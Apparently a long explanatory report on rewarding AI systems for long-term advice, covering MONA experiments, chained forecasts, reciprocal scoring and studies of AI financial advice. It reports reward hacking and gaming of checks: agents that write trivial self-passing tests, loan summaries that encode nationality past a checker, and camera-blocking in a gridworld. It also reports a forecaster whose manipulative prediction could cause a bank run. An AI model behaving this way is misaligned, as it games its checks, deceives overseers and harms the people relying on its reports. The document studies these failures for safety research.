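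Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task in which an agent decides on loans and must ignore the applicant's nationality. If the agent passes the nationality along in a hidden form, traders may notice and correctly predict a high reward. The price then rises, nobody reports the violation, and the overseer unknowingly rewards it. The researchers agree that when a market guides the reward, they can no longer claim that individual people understand the agent's strategy.

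Using a market is therefore safer than waiting for the real outcome and less safe than relying on the overseer's own judgement. A builder who wants the market's information could show the price to the overseer as one piece of evidence, and let the overseer reward only plans whose merits somebody can explain. For long investments, it is also hard to run a market that pays out in thirty years, which is one reason for interest in chains of shorter forecasts.

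### Writing tests and code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. Both methods used the same feedback, including a score for each step, and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier actions. The ordinary agents learned multi-step reward hacks in all three settings, so scoring each step isn't enough to prevent these hacks if training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps.

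In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. In the second step, the model wrote a program and received a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and repeated the training ten times with each method.

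The ordinary agent learned to make its second step easy. After about 500 training steps, when given a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The tests were valid and correct, so the trick did not lower the first step's score. Later in training, the agent settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same value.

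The MONA agent sorted the list. Across the evaluation, it earned less training reward than the ordinary agent but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. It tried multi-step hacks during training, but its score gave it no reason to keep them.

This experiment is encouraging about imperfect approval because the MONA agent improved even though the scorer ignored coverage, which matters a great deal for good tests. However, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve. Some of its progress may have come from recovering skills it already had, which would be easier than learning to plan something new.

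### Loan decisions

The second experiment used the same model to assess invented loan applications. The agent first wrote a summary that was meant to leave out the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application based only on that summary. A separate copy of the model checked each summary and applied a penalty of up to 1 for mentioning or hinting at nationality. The agent received 1 for a correct decision and -1 for a wrong one.

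The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. They wanted the agent to accept this lower score because ignoring nationality was fairer.

With ordinary training, the agent's score was close to perfect, and the checker found almost nothing to penalize. The agent's summaries carried the forbidden information in a form the checker missed. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the agent's performance dropped sharply, confirming that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance. Each method had five training runs.

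The checker, which supplied the only approval in the task, had almost no effect. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the results were much the same. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began. The loan results are therefore good evidence about the short horizon but weak evidence about far-sighted approval.

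In the same task, the researchers also tested approval that depended on outcomes. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, one that no longer learned, and had it make the loan decision. The reward for that decision replaced the checker's score as the approval for the summary. The agent still optimized only one step, but it soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to decide by nationality.

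The short horizon removed the agent's reason to cooperate with its own later decisions, but it gave no protection once the summary's score depended on what another model did with the summary. The same problem could arise if investment advice is scored by simulating a client who follows it. An adviser could learn to produce whatever makes the simulated client's account look healthy, and the overseer might never find out why that advice worked.

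Ordinary training had passed through a similar stage early on, when the agent's hack worked almost as well with a frozen model making the decisions. The agent later found a better hack that relied on its own second step to interpret the summary. Reward hacking can therefore begin with a simple trick that needs no coordination between the agent's steps and come to depend on such coordination.

### The camera gridworld

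The third experiment let the researchers vary the optimization horizon over many steps. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode as soon as it detects a box going in, so the agent should push in one box and stop. But there are two boxes, and the agent can block the camera with one, push the other into the hole, and then collect a second reward. Each move reduces the total reward by 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves.

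The researchers worked out the ideal behaviour using a reward that subtracts 1 for every box after the first. They then calculated how well the ideal agent would do from each position and used that figure as approval. With exact approval, an agent that optimized a single step learned to push in one box. Agents with longer horizons increasingly learned to block the camera.

To imitate a less accurate overseer, the researchers added random noise to the approval. The one-step agent failed more often, and good performance required a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, they could still find a horizon that gave good performance without hacking. Finding such a horizon in a real project would be harder, because the builder wouldn't have a list of which runs were hacks.

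Without approval, the agent was less capable and needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. Bad approval can therefore be worse for safety than none, and a builder who can't reliably judge long-term value may be better off with an agent that doesn't try to account for it.

In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. When the hack required more boxes, the agent could have a longer horizon without finding it. A builder could use this margin to give an agent more freedom, but would have to guess how many steps the easiest hack takes.

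The researchers also tested whether MONA works only by keeping agents from discovering hacks, by starting training with an agent that always blocked the camera. In all three runs, the agent stopped doing this under MONA and learned the intended behaviour. This supports the theorem's explanation that the hack disappears because it no longer earns the agent more reward.

These experiments are weaker evidence than they would be if the researchers had picked the tasks at random, because they designed the settings to make reward hacking easy to produce and observe. They had trouble getting multi-step training to work in more realistic settings. In a further experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but didn't settle on it, and ended up bidding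 much as they did under MONA. Because ordinary training produced no lasting hack, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA helps.

### Replacing exact approval with a learned approver

Real overseers can't solve a problem completely before scoring it. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing the exact approval in the camera task with approval from a program trained on examples. Heath began with the MONA team's released data. By the end of ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With exact approval, it never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

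Heath's learned approver used two simple classifiers, one to estimate the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour and the other to estimate the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval score was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent optimized one step at a time and never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases.

| | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval | MONA with learned approval |
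|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |
| Origin of the figures | Released data | Released data | Heath's own run |

The small amount of training makes the last column hard to interpret. Heath's runs used between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An episode lasts up to 50 moves, so 1,536 steps cover only about 31 full-length episodes. Heath also ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, so the 0% may reflect incompetence. With more training, the agent might learn the task, learn the hack, or do neither.

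The learned approver was also trained on examples with labels that identified hacks, an advantage many real overseers would lack. MONA's main attraction is that it should work when nobody can recognize a hack, and a classifier trained to detect hacks doesn't test that. The result still shows that replacing perfect approval with an estimate is a substantial engineering problem, even on a sixteen-square grid.

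### From two steps to ten years

A two-step task can provide useful evidence about the safety of long investments, because a multi-step hack needs only an action that sets it up and a later action that collects the reward. MONA trains the first action without counting the later reward, whether that reward arrives in two seconds or ten years. If approval doesn't depend on outcomes, a longer delay adds no incentive for the agent to learn such a hack.

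The experiments provide much weaker evidence that the agent's long-term advice would be good. The overseer in the coding task had to check whether a test was correct, which takes seconds and requires no forecast. In the grid, the researchers calculated approval by solving the whole game. None of the overseers had to estimate a payoff that depended on future interest rates, politics or the weather. The researchers could also check every agent against a known standard as soon as training ended, while checking a pension plan that way would take decades.

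How accurate an overseer needs to be depends on the choice. The agent only needs the better option to score higher, so the overseer can be badly wrong about amounts and still rank the options correctly. In the example of the client who can spend 110 now or receive 300 in ten years, the overseer applies a discount factor of 0.737 to the later sum. System B recommends investing as long as the overseer expects a payoff above 110/0.737, or about 149. The overseer could underestimate the true payoff by half and still score investing above spending.

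Much smaller errors can change the choice between that investment and the rival scheme that pays 250. If System B underestimates the investment by 30 and overestimates the rival by 30, its estimates are 270 and 280, and it recommends the wrong one. Approval from a reasonably informed overseer may therefore be accurate enough to get a system to recommend saving for retirement, but much too rough for choosing between two similar funds.

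## Getting long-range forecasts from a system that is scored soon

An overseer choosing between two similar funds needs more than a rough guess at their payoffs. A capable AI system may be able to forecast them better, but quick scoring gives it little incentive to do so. *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 Redwood Research post by Arun, describes an imaginary model, Requiem, whose developers always rewarded it soon after it answered. They could compare a forecast with the real outcome only if the outcome arrived within about a month. For later events, they rewarded whatever looked good at the time.

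Requiem's one-month forecasts are better than the best human forecasters'. Its three-month election forecast is more polished than its shorter ones but less accurate than the model could make it, because training taught the model to make distant forecasts impressive. The post proposes replacing the distant forecast with a chain of shorter ones, an idea Arun credits mostly to Alex Mallen. The post contains no experiments.

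### A chain of shorter forecasts

In August, the developers ask Requiem to predict the forecast it will make in September. In September, they ask it to predict its October forecast, and in October they ask who will win the November election. They score the August and September answers by how close each came to the next month's answer, and only the October answer against the election result.

The same method could cover ten years. Suppose a town wants to know the chance that a flood barrier will be finished within a decade. A model makes one forecast a year, F₁ to F₁₀. The town scores F₁ against F₂, F₂ against F₃ and so on, and scores F₁₀ against what happened. The optimization horizon is one year, even though the horizon of concern is ten.

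In November 2021, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* described a similar chain of prediction markets, spaced five years apart, on whether America's GDP will exceed China's in 2100. Few people would leave money in a market for eighty years, and a trader who knows that the chance is 52% when the price is 50% would make only about 4% once the price corrected. Bets on which narrow range the next market's price will fall into could pay much more.

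### Why the chain can work

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. A common example is the quadratic or Brier score, 1 − (y − x)², where y is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In a chain, x is the next forecast, X, which the forecaster doesn't know yet. The average loss is

E[(y − X)²] = (y − E[X])² + Var(X)

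The choice of y doesn't change the variance, so the best forecast is E[X], the average of the next forecasts that could occur.

Suppose the barrier needs a permit, which the town is as likely to get as not. Next year's forecast will be 80% if the town gets it and 40% if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% today will be off by 20 points either way, for a loss of 0.04. A forecast of 80% today will match next year's half the time and be off by 40 points the other half, for an average loss of 0.08.

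The 60% is also today's chance that the town will finish the barrier, because it averages over the two possible permit decisions. In general, today's expectation of tomorrow's expectation equals today's expectation of the event:

E₁[E₂[event]] = E₁[event]

Applying this at every link reduces the whole chain to the first forecaster's estimate of the event itself.

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) proved in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* that a quadratic score against a stand-in for the outcome rewards honesty only if the stand-in is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true probability. The chain therefore rewards honesty only if each forecaster expects the next one to be unbiased. Arun argues that this expectation is reasonable, because any mistake the current forecaster can foresee would also lower the next forecaster's score, so the next forecaster has a reason to avoid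 it. The argument assumes that the next forecaster is at least as good at spotting the mistake.

Honest forecasts can change a great deal over time, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to test language models for "belief entrenchment", a systematic tendency to move further towards a view they already favor. The test compares a model's confidence before and after a stretch of reasoning, rather than over months or years. In a chain where each forecast is scored against the next, entrenchment would exaggerate the early forecasts. If a model's forecast is 60% now and will predictably rise to 65%, then 65% is the best-scoring forecast today.

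### How small biases add up

Suppose the barrier's true chance is 50% throughout, and each forecaster reports 2 points more than the expected value of its target. F₁₀ is 52%, F₉ is 54%, and so on back to F₁, which is 70%. The first forecast is 20 points too high, although each forecaster added only 2 points of error.

A slight preference for optimism could produce this pattern. If a forecaster maximizes its quadratic score plus a small bonus b × y, where y is its forecast, its best answer is E[X] + b/2, so a bonus of 0.04 × y adds 2 percentage points at every link. Arun notes that the bias can compound exponentially if the forecaster instead expects a logarithmic score. This matters most for rare disasters, since a 1% chance that grows by a fifth at each of ten links becomes about 6%.

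Some errors enter only once. If the model is bad at predicting construction delays, F₁₀ will be inaccurate, and the earlier forecasts will pass that inaccuracy along without adding to it.

Splitting a bias across many links also reduces the loss it adds. A 20-point bias in a single forecast adds 0.04 to the average loss, while ten 2-point biases add 0.004 in total. The smaller biases are also hard to detect. If forecasts typically move by 15 points a year, a builder needs about 225 independent questions for a 2-point bias at one link to be twice its standard error. At the last link, where the result is yes or no, the builder would need about 2,500 if the true chances are near 50%.

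Arun expects training to correct such biases quickly, because every biased forecast misses its target. But if only F₁₀ is biased and the earlier forecasters predict it accurately, the error shows up only at the final check. Training then corrects F₁₀ first, F₉ a year later, and F₁ only after nine years. Temporal difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts each estimate towards the next one, works backwards in the same way. It can also supply the value estimates used to reward progress on a long project. Arun hopes to avoid much of the delay by explaining the arrangement to a model that already forecasts well, so that it can work out why honest forecasts are rewarded.

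Experiments with human traders suggest that the number of links matters. In *Investment Horizons and Price Indeterminacy in Financial Markets* (Hirota, Huber and colleagues, 2015), successive generations of investors traded a security in a laboratory market. Prices strayed further from its true value when investors had shorter horizons and the security changed hands more often. The same group's later study, *Speculation and Price Indeterminacy in Financial Markets*, also found that mispricing increased with the number of transfers before maturity.

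In *Asset price volatility and investment horizons*, Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra (2021) paid groups of six students to forecast the price of an asset worth 60. Their forecasts, for one, two or three periods ahead, also determined the current price. Large bubbles appeared only in groups that forecast one period ahead and had first seen an unsteady price history. Participants forecasting one period ahead tended to follow recent trends and made similar predictions. Evans, Hommes and colleagues, in *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, also link shorter horizons to stronger feedback from expectations to prices.

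Some AI models do better. In the price-forecasting experiments in *Machine Spirits* (2026), GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash settled on or very near the true value, while the smaller Qwen3-14B produced large bubbles. This is encouraging for chains of capable models. But the students in the earlier experiment could have found the value of 60 by dividing the dividend by the interest rate, and there is no such formula for a flood barrier's chances.

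### Why the last forecast needs a real outcome

Suppose the town never checks the outcome and instead scores F₁₀ against the next forecast, that forecast against the one after it, and so on. If every forecaster expects the next to say 90%, saying 90% earns a perfect score, whatever the barrier's real chance. A forecaster who honestly says 50% loses 0.16. Everyone could just as easily settle on 10%. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market that pays out according to its own final price as a bubble with no fundamental value.

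The same paper describes a market that worked without the planned check. Traders bet on whether scientific findings would replicate, but the replications took so long that the organizers paid the traders according to the final market prices. Those prices were right about 75% of the results. This is weak evidence for skipping the check, because the traders had expected one. A forecaster responds to the check it expects, so the model has to believe that the developers will carry it out. Arun therefore advises developers to build a record of keeping their commitments to AI systems.

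A check that might not happen can still work if a missed check means no score and the chance of missing it doesn't depend on the outcome. Suppose the town always records a finished barrier but loses the records of half the projects that fail. If the true chance of success is 50%, two thirds of the recorded projects are successes, so a forecast of 67% scores best. Astral Codex Ten suggests that doubts about a market's survival would reduce trading without necessarily distorting the price. That is plausible for a question about America's GDP, but less so for one about a financial collapse that could close the market.

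Arun considers the extreme case of developers asking a model whether AI systems will seize control. After a takeover, those systems might also control the model's score, so the model could give whatever answer they would reward. Arun recommends using chains mainly for questions that will be settled well before any such event. The developers must also be able to trust the measurement. If the town's final check is an inspection certificate, the chain forecasts whether the barrier will get a certificate, not whether it will hold back water.

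### Reciprocal scoring

Some forecasts can never be checked against an outcome. For example, a town that builds a flood barrier can't observe how many homes would have flooded without it. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose dividing forecasters with strong records into two independent teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other team to try to be accurate, their best strategy is to do the same.

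Everyone could also settle on a lazy answer. In one example, three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They could all say 0, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If they know that at least one of them will always do the serious work, and they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, 500 million is the only stable answer.

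Forecasters may also leave out information that they think the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to counter this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. To prevent cheating, they suggest using more than two teams and keeping them anonymous.

Their first experiment used questions with known answers, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The 1,284 participants forecast events less than four weeks away. One group competed for prizes based on the actual results. Another competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier tournaments. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. The table shows median errors in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, so lower numbers are better.

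| | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No accuracy incentive | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against events | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on the first measure and slightly worse on the second. It clearly did better than giving no incentive for accuracy. But the participants were trying to match an expert panel that had its own incentive to predict real events. A panel forecasting a century of flooding would lack that incentive.

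In the second experiment, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how thirteen policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. But their combined forecasts of total deaths without new policies were much too low. For 2020 they predicted 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was about 379,000. For all of 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by late September.

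Agreement between teams is therefore poor evidence that their numbers are right. Astral Codex Ten points out that forecasters could also agree because they had all found the same leading paper. The ranking of policies may still have been useful. Later research supported the low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave weaker support to ranking a strict stay-at-home order highest among single policies.

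Using copies of one AI model as the two teams would remove much of the protection. The copies would share blind spots and could converge on a convenient answer without communicating. A builder should use models from different developers, or include human experts whom the models know to be conscientious. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the broader approach, known as peer prediction, to evaluating language models and reports that it resists deception, but evaluating models is a different task from forecasting the next century.

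*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) combines peer prediction with a chain. The market has a chance of ending after each report, and it pays nearly all participants according to the final prediction, which is made by someone with more information than they had. This gives participants a reason to be honest if they expect the final forecaster to be honest. Witkowski and colleagues note that peer prediction generally also has stable outcomes in which people aren't truthful, and that evidence on how often this happens in practice is mixed.

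Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios. They argue that it would be worthwhile even if it brought only modest gains, and only for plans one to five years ahead.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Most research on scoring rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event it predicts, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. But investment forecasts often influence the outcome. For example, if a town hears that its barrier will probably fail, lenders may withdraw and make the forecast come true.

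Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is honest here if it remains correct after people have read it. Three forecasts meet that standard: 10%, 60% and 90%. The bank's customers would much prefer 10%, but the quadratic score gives 10% and 90% the same average loss, 0.09.

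The AI can score even better with a dishonest forecast. If it announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run rises to 94.6% and the AI's average loss falls to 0.054. An AI that optimized only its score would therefore make this announcement and probably ruin the bank.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast very close to an honest one if there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited. With more than two outcomes, no rule can guarantee this. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and proposes a simple class of rules to discourage it in a model that includes audits. These results don't ensure that an honest forecast is desirable, since a forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run can be honest.

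Forecasts can also determine which investment the overseer chooses. Suppose barrier A has an 80% chance of success and barrier B has a 5% chance. An honest forecaster leads the overseer to choose A and has an average loss of 0.16. A dishonest forecaster could report a 0% chance for A and the true 5% for B. The overseer would then choose B, nobody would test the false forecast about A, and the average loss would be only 0.0475. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies which rules reward an expert for honestly reporting both the best action and its likely result when the overseer sees only the result of the chosen action. Reciprocal scoring is another approach, because it can score the forecasts for both barriers against the other team's forecasts.

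Asking what usually happens when towns build barriers could make barriers appear to cause flood damage, because towns that expect severe floods are more likely to build them. Karger and colleagues avoid a similar error by asking what would happen if a government adopted a policy immediately and everything else stayed the same.

### Influencing the next forecast

In a chain, a forecaster can also gain by influencing the next forecast. Suppose the next forecaster gives weight w to today's answer, y, and weight 1 − w to an independent estimate, m. Today's loss is then

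(1 − w)²(y − m)²

When w is 0.5, the penalty for an error is a quarter of what it would be if the next forecaster worked independently. At 0.9 it is a hundredth, and at 1 there is no penalty. The town should therefore show later forecasters the underlying evidence but not the earlier forecasts or their explanations.

This doesn't stop a forecaster from influencing the project itself. Arun thinks it would be hard to shape the world just by answering the same question repeatedly, but much easier for an AI that also acts between forecasts. An agent managing the barrier could delay a risky test to keep next year's forecast close to this year's. A builder should give forecasting and management to different systems that don't share a score.

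Arun also warns against training another system to raise the chain's forecasts. An adviser trained this way could learn to propose plans that corrupt the final measurement. This is a more serious version of the problem that arises when a stronger predictor supplies approval. As with a market price, it is safer for the overseer to use the forecast as evidence than to score the adviser by it.

### Matching the method to the investment

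| Investment question | Suitable method | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Will the town finish the barrier within ten years? | A chain | A public record that the project's managers can't alter |
| How much will a retirement fund be worth in thirty years? | A chain with yearly links | An audited final value, including for funds that close early |
| Will a ten-year research programme produce a working treatment? | A chain | A definition of success agreed at the start |
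| Which of several programmes would do the most good if only one gets funding? | Reciprocal scoring | Independent teams with strong records |
| How much flood damage would a barrier prevent over a century? | Reciprocal scoring | Caution about the totals, even when the teams agree |
| Will a bank survive if the forecast is public? | Neither method alone | A way to stop the forecast from causing the failure |

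A biased chain can still help to compare investments. If it overestimates two funds by the same amount, the better fund still ranks higher. The comparison can go wrong if the bias differs between them, for example because the model has learned to overestimate new technology more than other investments.

To forecast a flood barrier's value over a century, a town could run a chain for the first ten years and have reciprocal teams estimate the barrier's remaining value at year ten. The chain could then account for construction delays and early repairs as they happen. But if the teams' estimate is 20% too high, even a perfect chain will carry that entire error back to the first forecast.

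## Judging long-term advice

An overseer can use forecasts to judge what a plan will probably deliver. Whether the plan suits a particular client also depends on when the client needs the money and how much risk they can bear. Nobody can check pension advice given to a 25-year-old against the result for forty years, but the system's builder can compare the advice now with a mathematical model of good decisions. The builder can also change the time span in the question, or the client's patience, and see whether the advice changes as it should.

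### A simulated lifetime of advice

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, simulated the lives of people who follow all of an AI model's advice about their money. They first had about 1,000 American adults write three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the next year, and one asking how to invest their savings. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount.

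The simulation follows 1,000 imaginary people from age 22, when they have no savings, through retirement at 65 to death at 90. Each year, the program picks messages from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment, and replaces the respondent's figures with the imaginary person's. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answers in 200 words or fewer. A smaller model turns the answer into dollar amounts for spending, bonds, diversified stock funds, individual stocks, and other risky assets such as gold and cryptocurrency. The program then draws pay changes, job losses and market returns at random. GPT-5.2 has no memory of its advice from earlier years.

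One imaginary 22-year-old earned $29,480 and wanted to start investing fairly safely. GPT-5.2 suggested building an emergency fund and then buying a broad index fund. The smaller model converted this advice into spending $22,847 and saving $6,633, with $1,000 of the savings in bonds and the rest in stock funds.

The researchers compared these choices with those produced by a life-cycle model, an economic model of a person who plans spending and investment to get the most well-being over a whole life. Such a person keeps spending fairly steady by saving in good years and drawing on savings in bad years and retirement. The researchers fitted the model to American data on pay, employment, taxes and market returns. They ran it through the same random events as the imaginary people, so that differences in outcome came from decisions and not luck.

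The advice was sound on the broad questions. More than 99% of the imaginary people held stocks at some point, while a third of the survey respondents held none. The recommended share of stocks fell after age 45, as it should under the life-cycle model, and nearly all the stock holdings were in diversified funds. In every age group, more than 20% of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while almost everyone who followed the AI's advice had a substantial buffer by age 30. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

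The comparison makes the advice look somewhat better than it is, because the imaginary people followed it every year for nearly seven decades, which real clients may not do.

### Job losses and market movements

The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. When an imaginary person lost their job and about half their income, GPT-5.2's advice was to cut spending by about half too, even if they had plenty of savings. In the life-cycle model, spending barely fell, because covering a loss of income is one of the main purposes of savings.

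GPT-5.2 also did little to rebalance portfolios. Suppose a client has 60% of a portfolio in stocks and the rest in bonds. If stocks rise by 20% while bonds stay flat, stocks will make up about 64% of the portfolio, and a client who still wants 60% should sell some. Choukhmane and colleagues measured how much of this drift remained after each year's advice. A slope of 0 would mean that the advice corrected all of it, and a slope of 1 that it corrected none. The life-cycle model's slope was about 0, an earlier study of real households found about 0.5, and GPT-5.2's was 1.01. The researchers think this is probably because GPT-5.2 usually said where to put new savings but not what to do with existing ones.

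The researchers wrote an "academic" prompt to find out how much of the weakness came from the questions. In it, they gave the client's age, income, job history and account balances, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and told the AI to act as a professional adviser who uses life-cycle planning.

| | Ordinary people's prompts | Academic prompt | Life-cycle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving rates that are multiples of 10% | 31% | 15% | No special tendency |
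| Retirement withdrawals of 4% of wealth or less | More than 85% | 9% | Almost none |
| Spending after a job loss | Falls by about half | Falls less and recovers sooner | Barely falls |
| Market drift left uncorrected | All of it | All of it | Almost none |

The better prompt reduced the reliance on round numbers and on the 4% rule, a popular guideline for how much retirees can safely withdraw each year. It did not help with rebalancing. A builder could therefore fix part of the problem with a form that collects the client's details, but would have to handle rebalancing another way, perhaps by asking directly about existing holdings.

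Smaller differences in wording also mattered over a lifetime. Prompts from people with low financial literacy led to about 4% less wealth at age 60 than prompts from people with high literacy, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks. Prompts from people who had never asked an AI for financial advice led to nearly 6% less, mainly because the model recommended saving less.

Women's prompts led to about 4% less wealth than men's. To see why, the researchers took prompts that didn't mention gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". Among prompts with the same label, those written by women lowered the recommended share of risky assets by 0.92 percentage points. Adding "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" to the same prompt lowered it by a further 0.54 points. This could be a bias or a reasonable inference about risk tolerance. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly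 good* reports Choukhmane's view that there is no agreement yet on how advice should vary with demographics, so this part of the test has no benchmark. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) uses a related method to examine how GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 use financial information and demographic cues.

### What the training horizon explains

*What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) quotes de Silva as saying that the way AI models learn "has nothing to do with" giving good financial advice. De Silva suggests that the models favour saving because their training data includes many texts about how little most people save. This could also explain their mistakes, since popular guides to personal finance are full of round numbers and the 4% rule.

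A system can give broadly sound advice about a whole lifetime even though nobody scored it on how lifetimes turned out. This is good evidence that a system can take the distant future into account without being trained on distant outcomes.

The study is much weaker evidence about how far ahead the systems optimize. The researchers tested commercial products and had no control over how OpenAI and Google had rewarded them in training. They also had no version of GPT-5.2 trained on lifetime outcomes for comparison. The poor advice after a job loss might come from a short training horizon, but it might equally come from the texts the model read, the 200-word limit or the low reasoning setting, which the researchers chose to save time and money. At least part of the problem came from the questions, because the academic prompt improved the advice without any change in training.

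A cleaner experiment would start with two copies of the same model. Each year, an overseer would score one copy's advice by how useful it seemed for the rest of the simulated client's life. The other copy's score would depend on the client's actual well-being later in the simulation. If only the second copy learned to handle job losses well, the difference would come from the scoring method.

### Changing the deadline

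A system with a general bias towards saving can appear to give good advice in a test where most people save too little. Changing the deadline reveals the bias, because saving is the wrong choice for some deadlines.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) wrote 960 investment questions that offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Many of the questions also gave a deadline for receiving the money. If the deadline is three years away, the ten-year option comes too late to be useful, however much it pays.

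The small open model Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option about half the time even when the deadline was between one and five years. Its answer depended mostly on the order of the options and almost not at all on the size of the reward. Of the 30 models compared, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. But the smaller Claude models appeared to follow a crude two-way rule that failed at longer deadlines, which a test using only three-year deadlines would not have shown.

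### Whose patience?

The right choice in the earlier example, between spending 110 now and receiving 300 in ten years, depends on the client. A client with a discount factor of 0.95 a year values the later sum at about 180 and should wait. A client with a factor of 0.85 values it at about 59 and should spend the money now. An adviser that tells both clients to wait is applying its own patience, or its overseer's, instead of theirs.

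Choukhmane and colleagues inferred what kind of client GPT-5.2's advice would suit. For the ordinary prompts, the best-fitting discount factor was 1.044 a year. Someone with that factor gives well-being at 65 about 5.6 times as much weight as well-being at 25. Few people feel this way, and almost none of the respondents mentioned wanting to leave an inheritance, which might have justified so much saving. The researchers suggest that the advice may be paternalistic, recommending extra saving to people who tend to save too little. With the academic prompt, the factor fell to 0.99, so the patience implied by the model's advice depends on the prompt.

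Asking a system about its own preferences is a poor substitute for testing its advice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between money now and more money later. Psychologists often describe the answers with a rate k, where a sum A that arrives after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today. The human comparison group had a k of about 0.013, which makes $100 in 100 days worth about $43 now. The model's k was 0.0025, which makes the same $100 worth $80 now.

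The model therefore looked very patient. But when the researchers varied the later sum to find where the model's choice switched, its average k was 0.076, which made it far less patient than the human group. When it reasoned step by step, it even chose $31 today over $620 in a week.

Telling a model who the client is can also go wrong. Studies have found that people with a heroin addiction tend to be less patient than others. When the researchers told the slightly larger Qwen3-8B to answer as such a person and to reason first, it chose the later reward in 22 of 27 questions, often mentioning recovery. It once agreed to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. The model had apparently chosen what it thought such a client ought to want instead of what the client would likely prefer. These models are small and leading ones may do better, but the test is easy to repeat on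 any of them.

### Moving a model's choices with a prompt

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, measured how far an instruction can shift a model's patience. They gave each of twelve models eight choices between an earlier and a later payment. The later payment was always 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier one came in one week and fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the eighth. Each model had to give the number of the question at which it would switch to waiting.

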